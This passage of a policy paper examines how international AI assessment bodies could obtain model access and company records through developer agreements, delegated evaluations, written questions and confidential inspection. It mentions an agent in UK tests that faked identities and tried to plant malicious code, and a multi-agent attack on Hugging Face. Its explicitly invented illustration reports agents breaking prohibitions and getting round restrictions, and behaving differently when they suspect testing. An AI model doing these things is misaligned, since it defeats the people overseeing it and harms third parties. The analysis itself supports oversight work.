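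None of these measures would resolve the July complaint about how the Panel ranked its topics. To resolve it, the Panel would have to publish which subjects it considered, why it chose some over others, and how, if at all, the availability of restricted evidence affected its choice.

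## Why developers grant or refuse access

Neither assessment body appears to have publicly asked a developer for access to a model or to company records, and no developer has publicly offered or refused it. Developers' treatment of government institutes and private evaluators is the best guide to how they would respond. Nearly all the access those groups had in 2026 was voluntary, and the terms changed several times that year.

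### Access for the British and American institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK AI Security Institute cannot compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill. In July 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had given the institute their recent core models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Six months earlier, Narayan had declined to say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or Meta had done so, citing commercial and security sensitivities in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

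The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both. In May 2026 it announced agreements with three more developers, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The new agreements cover testing before and after release, and allow testing in classified settings. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none.

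| Developer | Pre-release access for the UK institute | Agreement with CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, according to the minister in July 2026 | August 2024, since renegotiated |
| OpenAI | Yes, according to the minister in July 2026 | August 2024, since renegotiated |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, according to the minister in July 2026 | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Not among those the minister named | May 2026 |
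| xAI | Government declined to say in January 2026 | May 2026 |
| Meta | Government declined to say in January 2026 | Not named in the May announcement |

Some arrangements may be secret, so a gap in the table does not prove that a developer refused access. No Chinese developer seems to have announced a comparable arrangement with a foreign evaluator.

### When Washington objected

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Similar American organisations did receive the model.

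Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an unnamed official who gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. Anthropic had written in its launch announcement that it was working with the government to extend access to international partners. The gap is therefore probably due more to the government's wishes than to any reluctance at Anthropic, although the company declined to comment.

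The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had since changed its mind, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. By then, Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days. The institute did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release in November.

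A developer's consent may therefore not be enough to secure access. If the US government hesitated over a close ally with vetted staff, it would probably object more strongly to a panel with members from China, Russia and Iran. An assessment body would need to know the government's position before it could infer much from a company's answer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR had access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, under an unpaid agreement that let it use the model for ten business days and see the model's reasoning text (METR, 2026). However, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

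Six weeks later Anthropic began giving a METR team much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as "employee-like" and says that METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators had company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could require them to redact some sensitive findings.

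OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations whose staff will work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

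The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work existed yet, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

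Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, distinguishes Altman's pledge from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly meets the accord but not the pledge. The accord is worded loosely enough that a developer could satisfy it with evaluators it chose itself, without involving an international panel.

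### What a developer gains

A developer that gives outsiders access can cite their findings to support its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk from automated AI research as low and adds that METR's testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Readers who saw only that sentence might not realise how much of METR's evidence came from Anthropic. METR had disclosed this, but Anthropic still gained outside support while supplying most of the material and keeping the right to edit the summary.

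The UN Panel could not offer such support on the same terms. Apart from its briefs, it publishes once a year, so it would rarely have an assessment ready when a company launches a model. Letting a company edit the text would also damage the Panel's reputation. But its opinion could influence governments that METR's does not. A health ministry in Indonesia or Kenya may never have heard of METR and may distrust an assurance from the US Commerce Department. A company that wants to sell to such governments would benefit from a record of openness with a body those governments helped create.

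Evaluators also find faults that developers can repair. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI discovered two new security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and the company fixed them within one business day. British testers found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Such findings directly benefit developers in return for the staff time that access requires, but panel members who only read documents would seldom produce them. Their requests might still lead a developer to discover a problem, as when METR asked Anthropic for transcripts and the company found a break-in it had missed.

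Good relations with governments also matter to developers. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, ordered Anthropic in June to get a licence before letting foreigners use its strongest models. A company exposed to such orders has reason to cooperate with the department's testers even if it expects to learn nothing from them. Neither assessment body can grant or refuse licences, so companies don't have this reason to cooperate with them.

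Voluntary access may also help a developer avoid stricter rules. Narayan defended Britain's voluntary system in 2026 but did not rule out legislation, and a minister can defend that system only while companies cooperate. The autumn pledges followed the disclosures about the attack on Hugging Face, and that timing fits this motive and a sincere change of mind equally well. On 30 November, Burnham, the UK Prime Minister, told a parliamentary committee that some people in the leading laboratories wanted governments to intervene (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A company that already admits evaluators may even favour a law that puts the same burden on its competitors.

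Competition between developers can have a similar effect without a law. According to Mowshowitz, Altman made the September pledge in response to Anthropic's. If one large developer opened some records to an assessment body, the others would have to explain why they had not.

### What a developer risks

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, such as details of training and computing power. Sharing this material only with an evaluator reduces that problem but creates another place from which it can leak. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a large amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the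 attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it regards both incidents as near misses. They happened even though METR had security consultants and handles such material routinely, so a developer could reasonably expect more security problems with 40 part-time panel members.

A developer may also worry that an outsider's mistake in testing will damage its reputation as much as one of its own. In the UK institute's cyber tests in July, one agent created false online identities and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, eWeek reported. The institute had chosen the permissive test conditions, but the news coverage named the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

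Access takes employees' time. Engineers have to set up accounts and safeguards, and someone has to answer questions and supervise visits. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may have few people experienced in this work, and suggest common standards and a single contact person to reduce the burden. By November, OpenAI had four outside teams to accommodate and Anthropic had at least three. A panel with no testers of its own would compete with them for the same employees' time and need more explanation.

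Testing before release can also delay a product. If outside testing began after the company had finished its own, twenty business days (about 28 calendar days) would take up 40% of the 69 days between Anthropic's releases of Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. Much of the outside testing can run alongside internal testing, but Charnock and colleagues warn that the model may change in the meantime, so evaluators may test a version customers never use.

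An assessment body that reports once a year could avoid the problem of delay almost entirely by asking only about released models. Answering such a request would also reveal less about a company's plans.

Legal exposure is harder to remove. If outsiders record that a company knew of a dangerous behaviour before it released a model, someone later harmed could use that record in court. The company's own files may contain the same facts, but an independent summary is easier to find and more persuasive. Lawyers may therefore prefer a narrow scope, like that of METR's investigation at OpenAI, which excluded staff conduct. The company would be less exposed if the assessment body asked only how often failures occur and why, but the body could then say little about how well the company had managed them.

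A critical finding from the UN Panel would reach more governments than one from METR and might influence regulation in many countries at once. The developer would also have less control over the text. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is fair for a security flaw, and an annual schedule would usually leave enough time. The delay would be harder to justify if the panel found that a company's safety claim was wrong, because customers might rely on the claim while they waited.

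### Why national institutes are easier partners

Government institutes can offer a developer most of these benefits at lower risk. CAISI can bring in experts from across the US government and test in classified settings, and Britain's institute can call on the National Cyber Security Centre. Each institute's staff are public employees in one country, under one set of secrecy laws. When they find a flaw, they can tell the company privately and help fix it.

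Developers can also expect discretion from government institutes. The agreements with CAISI support "information-sharing" and voluntary product improvements, but the announcement doesn't promise that results will be published. The UK institute aims to publish where it can, but the government does not disclose which models it has received. An assessment body exists to inform the public and all governments, so it cannot offer the same discretion. Secrecy makes the institutes attractive to developers, but it also keeps much of the institutes' evidence out of the two assessment bodies' reports.

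The Safety Report is better placed than the UN Panel to overcome this, because much of its secretariat works at the UK institute. A developer that trusts the institute might let it pass on a summary, and would not have to vet a new organisation. But in September the institute lacked access to a model that a private American evaluator had already tested. A body that relied on one national institute would be affected by that country's disputes with Washington.

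### What the law requires

British law does not require developers to admit evaluators. Burnham proposed four principles for international discussion, one of which is that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should check how developers manage risks. Burnham plans to take the principles into Britain's G20 presidency. They are not law, and the proposal does not specify who would choose the experts. Governments that want an international scientific body to have access could raise this at the G20, before the principles become detailed rules.

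Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators appropriate access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues report that the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. METR had half that time with Mythos 5.1. This falls short of the code's benchmark but does not prove a breach, because the benchmark covers most evaluations, not all.

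The code concerns evaluators who test models for a developer's risk assessment, and gives no right of access to a scientific body that wants to write a report. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act is stronger. It allows the European Commission to request access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts, who can include members of the EU's own scientific panel. The UN Panel and the Safety Report have no equivalent power, and would benefit only if the Commission published or shared what it learned.

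According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early that month, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would give powers to American officials, so an international body would again depend on what those officials chose to share.

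Legal duties could still help the two bodies indirectly. A company that must prepare a test report for a regulator can show it to a panel with little extra work, much as pesticide manufacturers reuse studies produced for national authorities. Evaluators whose access is required by law also need not fear losing it if they criticize the company. But regulators often keep such reports confidential, and a company may volunteer less once the law has defined the minimum.

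### Models that need no permission

Scientists can study open-weight models without negotiating with anyone, and a developer cannot withdraw a copy they have already downloaded. Groups in different countries can repeat one another's tests on exactly the same model years later. Open weights solve several problems that closed models create for an assessment body, including unequal treatment of its members, since a researcher in Tehran can examine the same weights as one in Toronto. The remaining obstacle is the computing power that the largest models need.

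The release of open weights partly makes up for the lack of agreements with Chinese developers, who produce the best open-weight models. Outsiders can measure what those models do whether or not the companies cooperate. But they still can't see the companies' internal records, and a developer that disliked the results could decide not to release its next model's weights.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. If the time horizons of both double every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure, then open-weight models' time horizons are a little over half as long as those of closed models with a three-month lag, and less than a third as long with a six-month lag. An assessment body that tested only open-weight models would therefore underestimate current capabilities, and its assessment would not cover any stronger models that companies use internally.

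For some questions, the lag between closed and open-weight models is an advantage. Suppose a developer reports that its newest closed model can help a novice with a dangerous laboratory procedure, and outsiders cannot check the claim. Six months later, scientists could test whether open-weight models can do the same with their safeguards removed. If they can, governments would learn that the ability was now available to anyone with the necessary computers and that no developer could recall it. That may matter more to them than exactly when a closed model first had it. The result would not confirm the developer's original claim, however, because the models differ.

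## Ways to bring restricted evidence into an assessment

Neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report can make a developer open its models or files. Both could still get more evidence from companies into their reports, and the options range from improving what companies publish to setting up their own testing unit. Several researchers have proposed designs for an international assessment of AI, but these proposals focus mainly on who should sit on the assessing body and how governments should take part, and much less on access to models.

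### Published evidence with fuller disclosure

An assessment body can use only sources that any reader can obtain and try to get companies to publish more. It could write a template for test reports, with a fixed list of results to report and the conditions of each test. Developers would publish a completed template for every model they release, whatever the results. Authors would compare the completed templates, and readers could check the comparisons.

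The most useful entry might be a list of the tests that the company ran but did not report, with the reason for each omission. At present, readers cannot tell whether a result was left out because it was alarming, uninteresting or confidential.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI that would bring experts together to seek a consensus on opportunities and risks, much as the IPCC does for climate. The Commission would work mainly from existing research. The paper's co-authors, who included Yoshua Bengio and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, expected a shortage of research to assess, and suggested that the Commission attract more by holding conferences and publishing research agendas. They did not propose giving it access to models. A research agenda can draw academics to a neglected question, but it does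 not let them study evidence that companies keep private, such as incident logs.

Fuller disclosure would also reveal little about models that a company uses only internally, because there is no release to prompt a report. If the template is voluntary, the least open companies will probably leave the most fields blank.

### Written questions to every developer

An assessment body could send the same short list of questions to every developer above a public threshold, then publish the answers in full and name the developers that did not reply. Authors would cite each answer as the company's own statement. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. Asking every developer the same questions is an easy way to start pooling what they know.

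The questions would need to be specific. A general question about how a company keeps its agents secure would produce public relations material. It would be better to ask how many times in the past six months an agent got round a network restriction during training or testing, and how the company searched for such cases. The search method matters because a company that had four incidents and searched a random 1% of its records would have only about a 4% chance of finding any of them.

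If a panel put ten questions to each of eight developers, a small secretariat could publish the 80 answers without special security. But company lawyers would probably draft the answers, and outsiders could not check them against the companies' records.

Two published proposals would have scientists talk to developers instead. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the full version of the Oxford Martin design, Morse, Trager and Lall proposed an industry advisory council that would meet the Panel's experts at least three times a year. They argued that people in industry know more than anyone else about AI's capabilities and risks, and may share more if the meetings are regular. The council could also add footnotes to the annual report by unanimous agreement. Readers can see a footnote, so it is a better outlet for companies' objections than private comments on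 a draft. However, rival companies would rarely all agree, except perhaps when a finding criticised the whole industry.

In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls for structured dialogue between frontier developers, member states and scientists. The proposal does not include access to models or records. The panel finds the existing venues, which include AI summits, standards bodies and an industry forum, "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and describes a UN platform as "one promising option" for continuous talks open to every country.

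Such talks could help the Panel learn what records companies keep and which questions they can answer. But companies may be guarded in front of governments that regulate them. The Panel could follow up an interesting remark with a written question, so that the answer becomes public.

### Delegated evaluation

An evaluator with model access could run a test at an assessment body's request, and the body could then weigh the published result like any other research. The UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach is the closest precedent, but the Panel did not request METR's investigation or help set its questions. If the Panel had been involved from the start, it could have asked for an examination of what OpenAI's staff knew in May. OpenAI might have refused, but the Panel could have reported the refusal.

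Morse and colleagues suggested a weaker link with evaluators. Their proposed working group on capabilities and risks would draw on existing work by government AI safety institutes, and its tasks do not include testing models or ordering tests.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, went further by naming the international network of these institutes as a possible host for a yearly report on advanced AI. The other candidates were the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the International Science Council. If the institutes hosted the report, its writers could get test results quickly, but they would also have to judge their hosts' tests.

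Scientists from rival companies and countries may be able to agree on what to test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, all taking part as individuals. The group called for companies and countries to share information, and argued that research on managing AI's risks is often in their mutual interest, at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. Agreeing on research priorities is easier than opening a model to outsiders, but a shared test protocol seems within reach.

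An assessment body that delegates testing cannot order evaluators to take on a question, and few organisations could do the work. An evaluator may also lose its access in a political dispute, as the UK AI Security Institute did in September, or sign terms that prevent it from publishing. The body should settle the right to publish before testing begins.

### An illustration: how often agents break explicit instructions

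The following delegated evaluation is an illustration, and its developers, evaluators and results are invented.

The UN Panel wrote in July that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating, but it did not estimate how often they occur. One of its working groups therefore asks how often agents doing office and programming work break an explicit prohibition.

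The group defines a violation as a recorded action, such as changing a file outside a permitted folder, to avoid any argument about what the agent intended. The Panel has said that evaluations must cover the deployed system, including its tools and users, so the evaluators test each agent in the form that customers use. Impossible tasks contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, so the group wants to know whether they make violations more likely. In one third of the tasks, the agent cannot succeed without breaking the rule.

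Two evaluators, a government institute in one country and a university laboratory in another, agree on a protocol with the working group and publish it before testing. The protocol sets the number of tasks, the tools, what counts as a violation and how to handle runs that crash. Each evaluator writes 1,500 tasks, so each agent is tested on 3,000, enough to detect fairly rare failures.

The tasks stay secret until testing ends, because developers could otherwise train their agents on them. To show that they have not swapped any tasks afterwards, the evaluators publish a hash of each task file, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing a single letter in the file would change the hash. Once the tasks are public, anyone can recompute the hashes and check that they match.

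**Asking the developers.** The working group sends the same letter to six developers on the same day. The main test needs no special access, since the evaluators can use released agents through the public interface. In the letter, the group asks each developer for the agents' reasoning text during the test and for a search of the company's usage logs for similar violations. To check the search, an evaluator would review a random sample of logs on the company's own computers.

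Two developers agree to both requests. A third offers log extracts it has chosen itself, which the evaluators decline because they would not be able to tell what was missing. Two more refuse, citing customers' privacy. The last is waiting for a government to say whether it needs an export licence. The group publishes all six replies. Meanwhile, the evaluators run the main test on all six agents.

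| Invented results | Trials | Violations | Overall rate | Range across the six agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks | 12,000 | 36 | 0.3% | 0.1% to 0.7% |
| Impossible tasks | 6,000 | 240 | 4% | 1% to 9% |

On the impossible tasks, one evaluator finds a violation rate of 4.4% and the other 3.6%. If the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine, so the results are reasonably consistent.

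The logs of the two cooperating developers show violations in 0.2% and 0.6% of sessions with an explicit prohibition. In the main test, the first company's agent broke the rule in 0.1% of solvable tasks and 1% of impossible ones, and the second company's in 0.4% and 6%. Each company's rate in real use falls between its two test results, as one would expect, since customers sometimes set impossible tasks too.

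The reasoning text is less reassuring. In 40% of runs, these two agents considered that they might be in a test, and they broke the rule half as often in those runs as in the others. If the suspicion caused the difference, their violation rate without it would be 25% higher than the measured rate.

The evaluators publish the method, the tasks, the totals and the companies' comments. They hold back transcripts that show how an agent got round a restriction until the developer has fixed the weakness. They do not rank the companies, because the difference between two and five violations in 2,000 solvable tasks is too small to show reliably which agent is safer. The Panel then grades each finding.

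| Finding | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break explicit prohibitions more often when they cannot otherwise finish the task | Robust: six agents and two evaluators | High | High |
| In real use, agents break them in fewer than 1% of sessions | Limited: logs from two of six developers | High | Low, since the other four may differ |
| Unreleased agents behave in the same way | None | None | No finding |

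The 18,000 trials would cost $72,000 at the price of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 if the agents wrote 100,000 tokens in each. The evaluators would also need perhaps 200 person-days. The work would take 16 weeks, with four weeks each for comments on the protocol, developers' replies, testing and final checks. If the Panel began in January 2027, it would have the results around the end of April, which is too late to influence the annual report due in May, but it could use them in a thematic brief.

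This evaluation would not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, which many agents carried out together. The UN Panel warns that testing agents one at a time cannot detect risks that emerge when several agents interact. To study those risks, the working group would need another protocol, and the evaluators would need a much more secure place to run it.

### A small team that inspects records

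Pouget and colleagues noted in 2024 that the first Safety Report had "no mechanism to incorporate classified or proprietary data". They wanted the next report to use a wider range of sources, but warned that legal concerns, competition and conflicts of interest could affect what companies chose to share. Their executive summary does not mention access to models.

A team of two to four panel members with no ties to a developer could read internal risk reports, full test results or incident logs under a confidentiality agreement. Each would write down a judgement before discussing it with the others, so that the most senior reader did not sway the rest. The team would then give the whole panel a summary, which the company could check for secrets and factual errors.

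Jackson and colleagues call for "transparent and tiered disclosure" in modelling AI risks. If a panel took this approach, the team would see the original records, the full panel would see a detailed summary, and the public would see a shorter one. METR's review of Anthropic's private risk report shows that reading even one private document can reveal a weakness that the public version conceals.

Panel members who cannot see the records may doubt the team's conclusion. One solution is to let them nominate an additional reader, who would accept the same confidentiality terms. The team should also report its own disagreements, for example by stating that three of four readers found the company's monitoring inadequate.

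Letting governments edit the report would make the problem worse. Under the design by Morse and colleagues, a council of 40 member states could change the annual report's wording by a two-thirds majority, so 27 governments could rewrite a finding without having seen the records behind it. Governments don't have to approve the text of the UN Panel's reports or the Safety Report, so both could avoid this.

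### A permanent testing unit

An assessment body with its own testers could run the same tests every year and study subjects that other evaluators neglect, such as safety in less common languages. It could also respond to a new claim within weeks, without waiting for an outside evaluator to take an interest.

Ho and colleagues proposed something similar as a separate institution. Their AI Safety Project, modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would give leading researchers computing power and advanced models for work on reducing AI's risks. They identified model access as one of its main challenges, and doubted whether it was worth drawing safety researchers away from the leading companies. This is the clearest discussion of model access in the four proposals, but it concerns a research laboratory rather than the Commission that would assess the evidence.

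Panels have good reason to keep testing separate from assessment. Panel members already assess some of their own papers, but a testing unit would tie the whole panel's reputation to the unit's results. If an outside evaluator found a mistake in one of the unit's tests, the panel would have a stake in a dispute it was judging.

A unit with twenty staff would also cost $5 million a year before any spending on computing or security, assuming $250,000 per person including overheads. It would still need companies' consent to test unreleased models, and it would compete with existing evaluators for specialists.

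### Rules for citing restricted evidence

In their July critique of the UN Panel's preliminary report, Tucker and colleagues argued that independence depends partly on "whose evidence is admitted and how its provenance is weighed". An assessment body could answer this objection by limiting how much confidence its authors can place in each kind of evidence. The table shows one possible scale.

| Evidence | What the authors should state | Highest confidence allowed |
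|---|---|---|
| A public test that outsiders can repeat | Test conditions and date | High |
| A restricted test by two independent evaluators, with a published method | Who ran it, with what access, and what they withheld | High |
| A restricted test by one evaluator | The same, and that nobody has repeated it | Medium |
| Company records that the readers selected | How many people read them and how they chose them | Medium |
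| Company records that the company selected | Who selected them and from how large a collection, if known | Low |
| A company statement that nobody has checked | That it is the company's own claim | Low, and never the only support for a main finding |

These are upper limits, so a badly designed public test would still deserve low confidence, as would a restricted test of only a few tasks.

Authors should cite a dated document or test result, never a conversation. An outside custodian should keep a sealed copy in case someone later reports an error. If the company will not let a copy leave its premises, the custodian could keep a hash of the file instead. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the contents but would let an investigator confirm that a document the company later hands over is the same one.

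Authors should also say what they would have concluded from the public evidence alone. In the illustration, the main test supports the finding about impossible tasks even without company records, but the Panel could say very little about real use without the logs. A reader who distrusts the companies could accept the first finding and set aside the second.

The secrecy should have a review date. Details of a security flaw may need to stay secret for three months and a training method for several years, so authors should ask at each new edition what the company can now release. If the company has destroyed the records or closed them to inspection, the authors should lower their confidence in the finding or drop it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to post updated versions of its September brief and list the earlier ones, which would let readers see how findings change.

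### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Evidence gained | Openness to checking | Security risk | Cost to the body | Speed | Company consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published evidence with fuller disclosure | Comparable test results, but little about internal models | Full | Very low | Low | Weeks after companies publish | Needed for new disclosures, unless a law requires them |
| Written questions | Incident counts and search methods | Answers are public, records are not | Low | Low | Two or three months | Needed |
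| Delegated evaluation | New test results and some usage data | Method and totals are public, some transcripts are not | Moderate, mostly for the evaluator | Low to moderate, if evaluators fund themselves | About four months | Needed only for non-public models and records |
| Small team inspecting records | Internal reports, logs and full test results | Only a few readers can check | Moderate to high | Moderate | Several months, including negotiations | Needed |
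| Permanent testing unit | New tests on demand, repeated over years | Depends on what the unit publishes | High | High | A year or more to set up, then weeks | Needed only for non-public models and records |

Delegated evaluation best balances new evidence with openness, because much of it can go ahead even when companies refuse to help. However, it reveals little of what a company already knows. The small team can reveal more, but its findings are the hardest for others to check. Written questions produce weaker evidence than either, but they require so few resources that a body could send them every year and use the answers to decide what to test or inspect next.

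For the UN Panel, a reporting template and written questions fit the mandate best, because both produce public documents that it can analyse. On the wider reading of "existing research", the Panel could also use delegated evaluations that it does not pay for and a team that reads finished internal reports, though perhaps not raw logs. A permanent testing unit would almost certainly need new terms of reference from the General Assembly and money that the Panel does not have.

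The Safety Report is better suited to confidential work than the UN Panel, because its team can change its procedures more easily and much of its secretariat works at the UK AI Security Institute. The UN Panel is better placed to question companies publicly, because every member state would see a refusal.

The Safety Report's team could inspect restricted records and publish what it found, and the UN Panel could then cite the result. Pouget and colleagues recommended a similar division between two complementary reports: a broad UN assessment produced over several years with deep government involvement, and a faster report on advanced AI led by independent scientists. The UN Panel is faster and less governmental than they proposed, but the division still makes sense for restricted evidence.

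Pouget and colleagues suggested that the UN Panel and the Safety Report share advisers or staff, but warned that too close a connection could slow or compromise the independent report. Bengio's roles in both bodies already connect them. If the Panel repeated a Safety Report finding based on confidential records, readers might think the two reports had reached it independently. The Panel would need to state that both relied on the same few people reading the same files.
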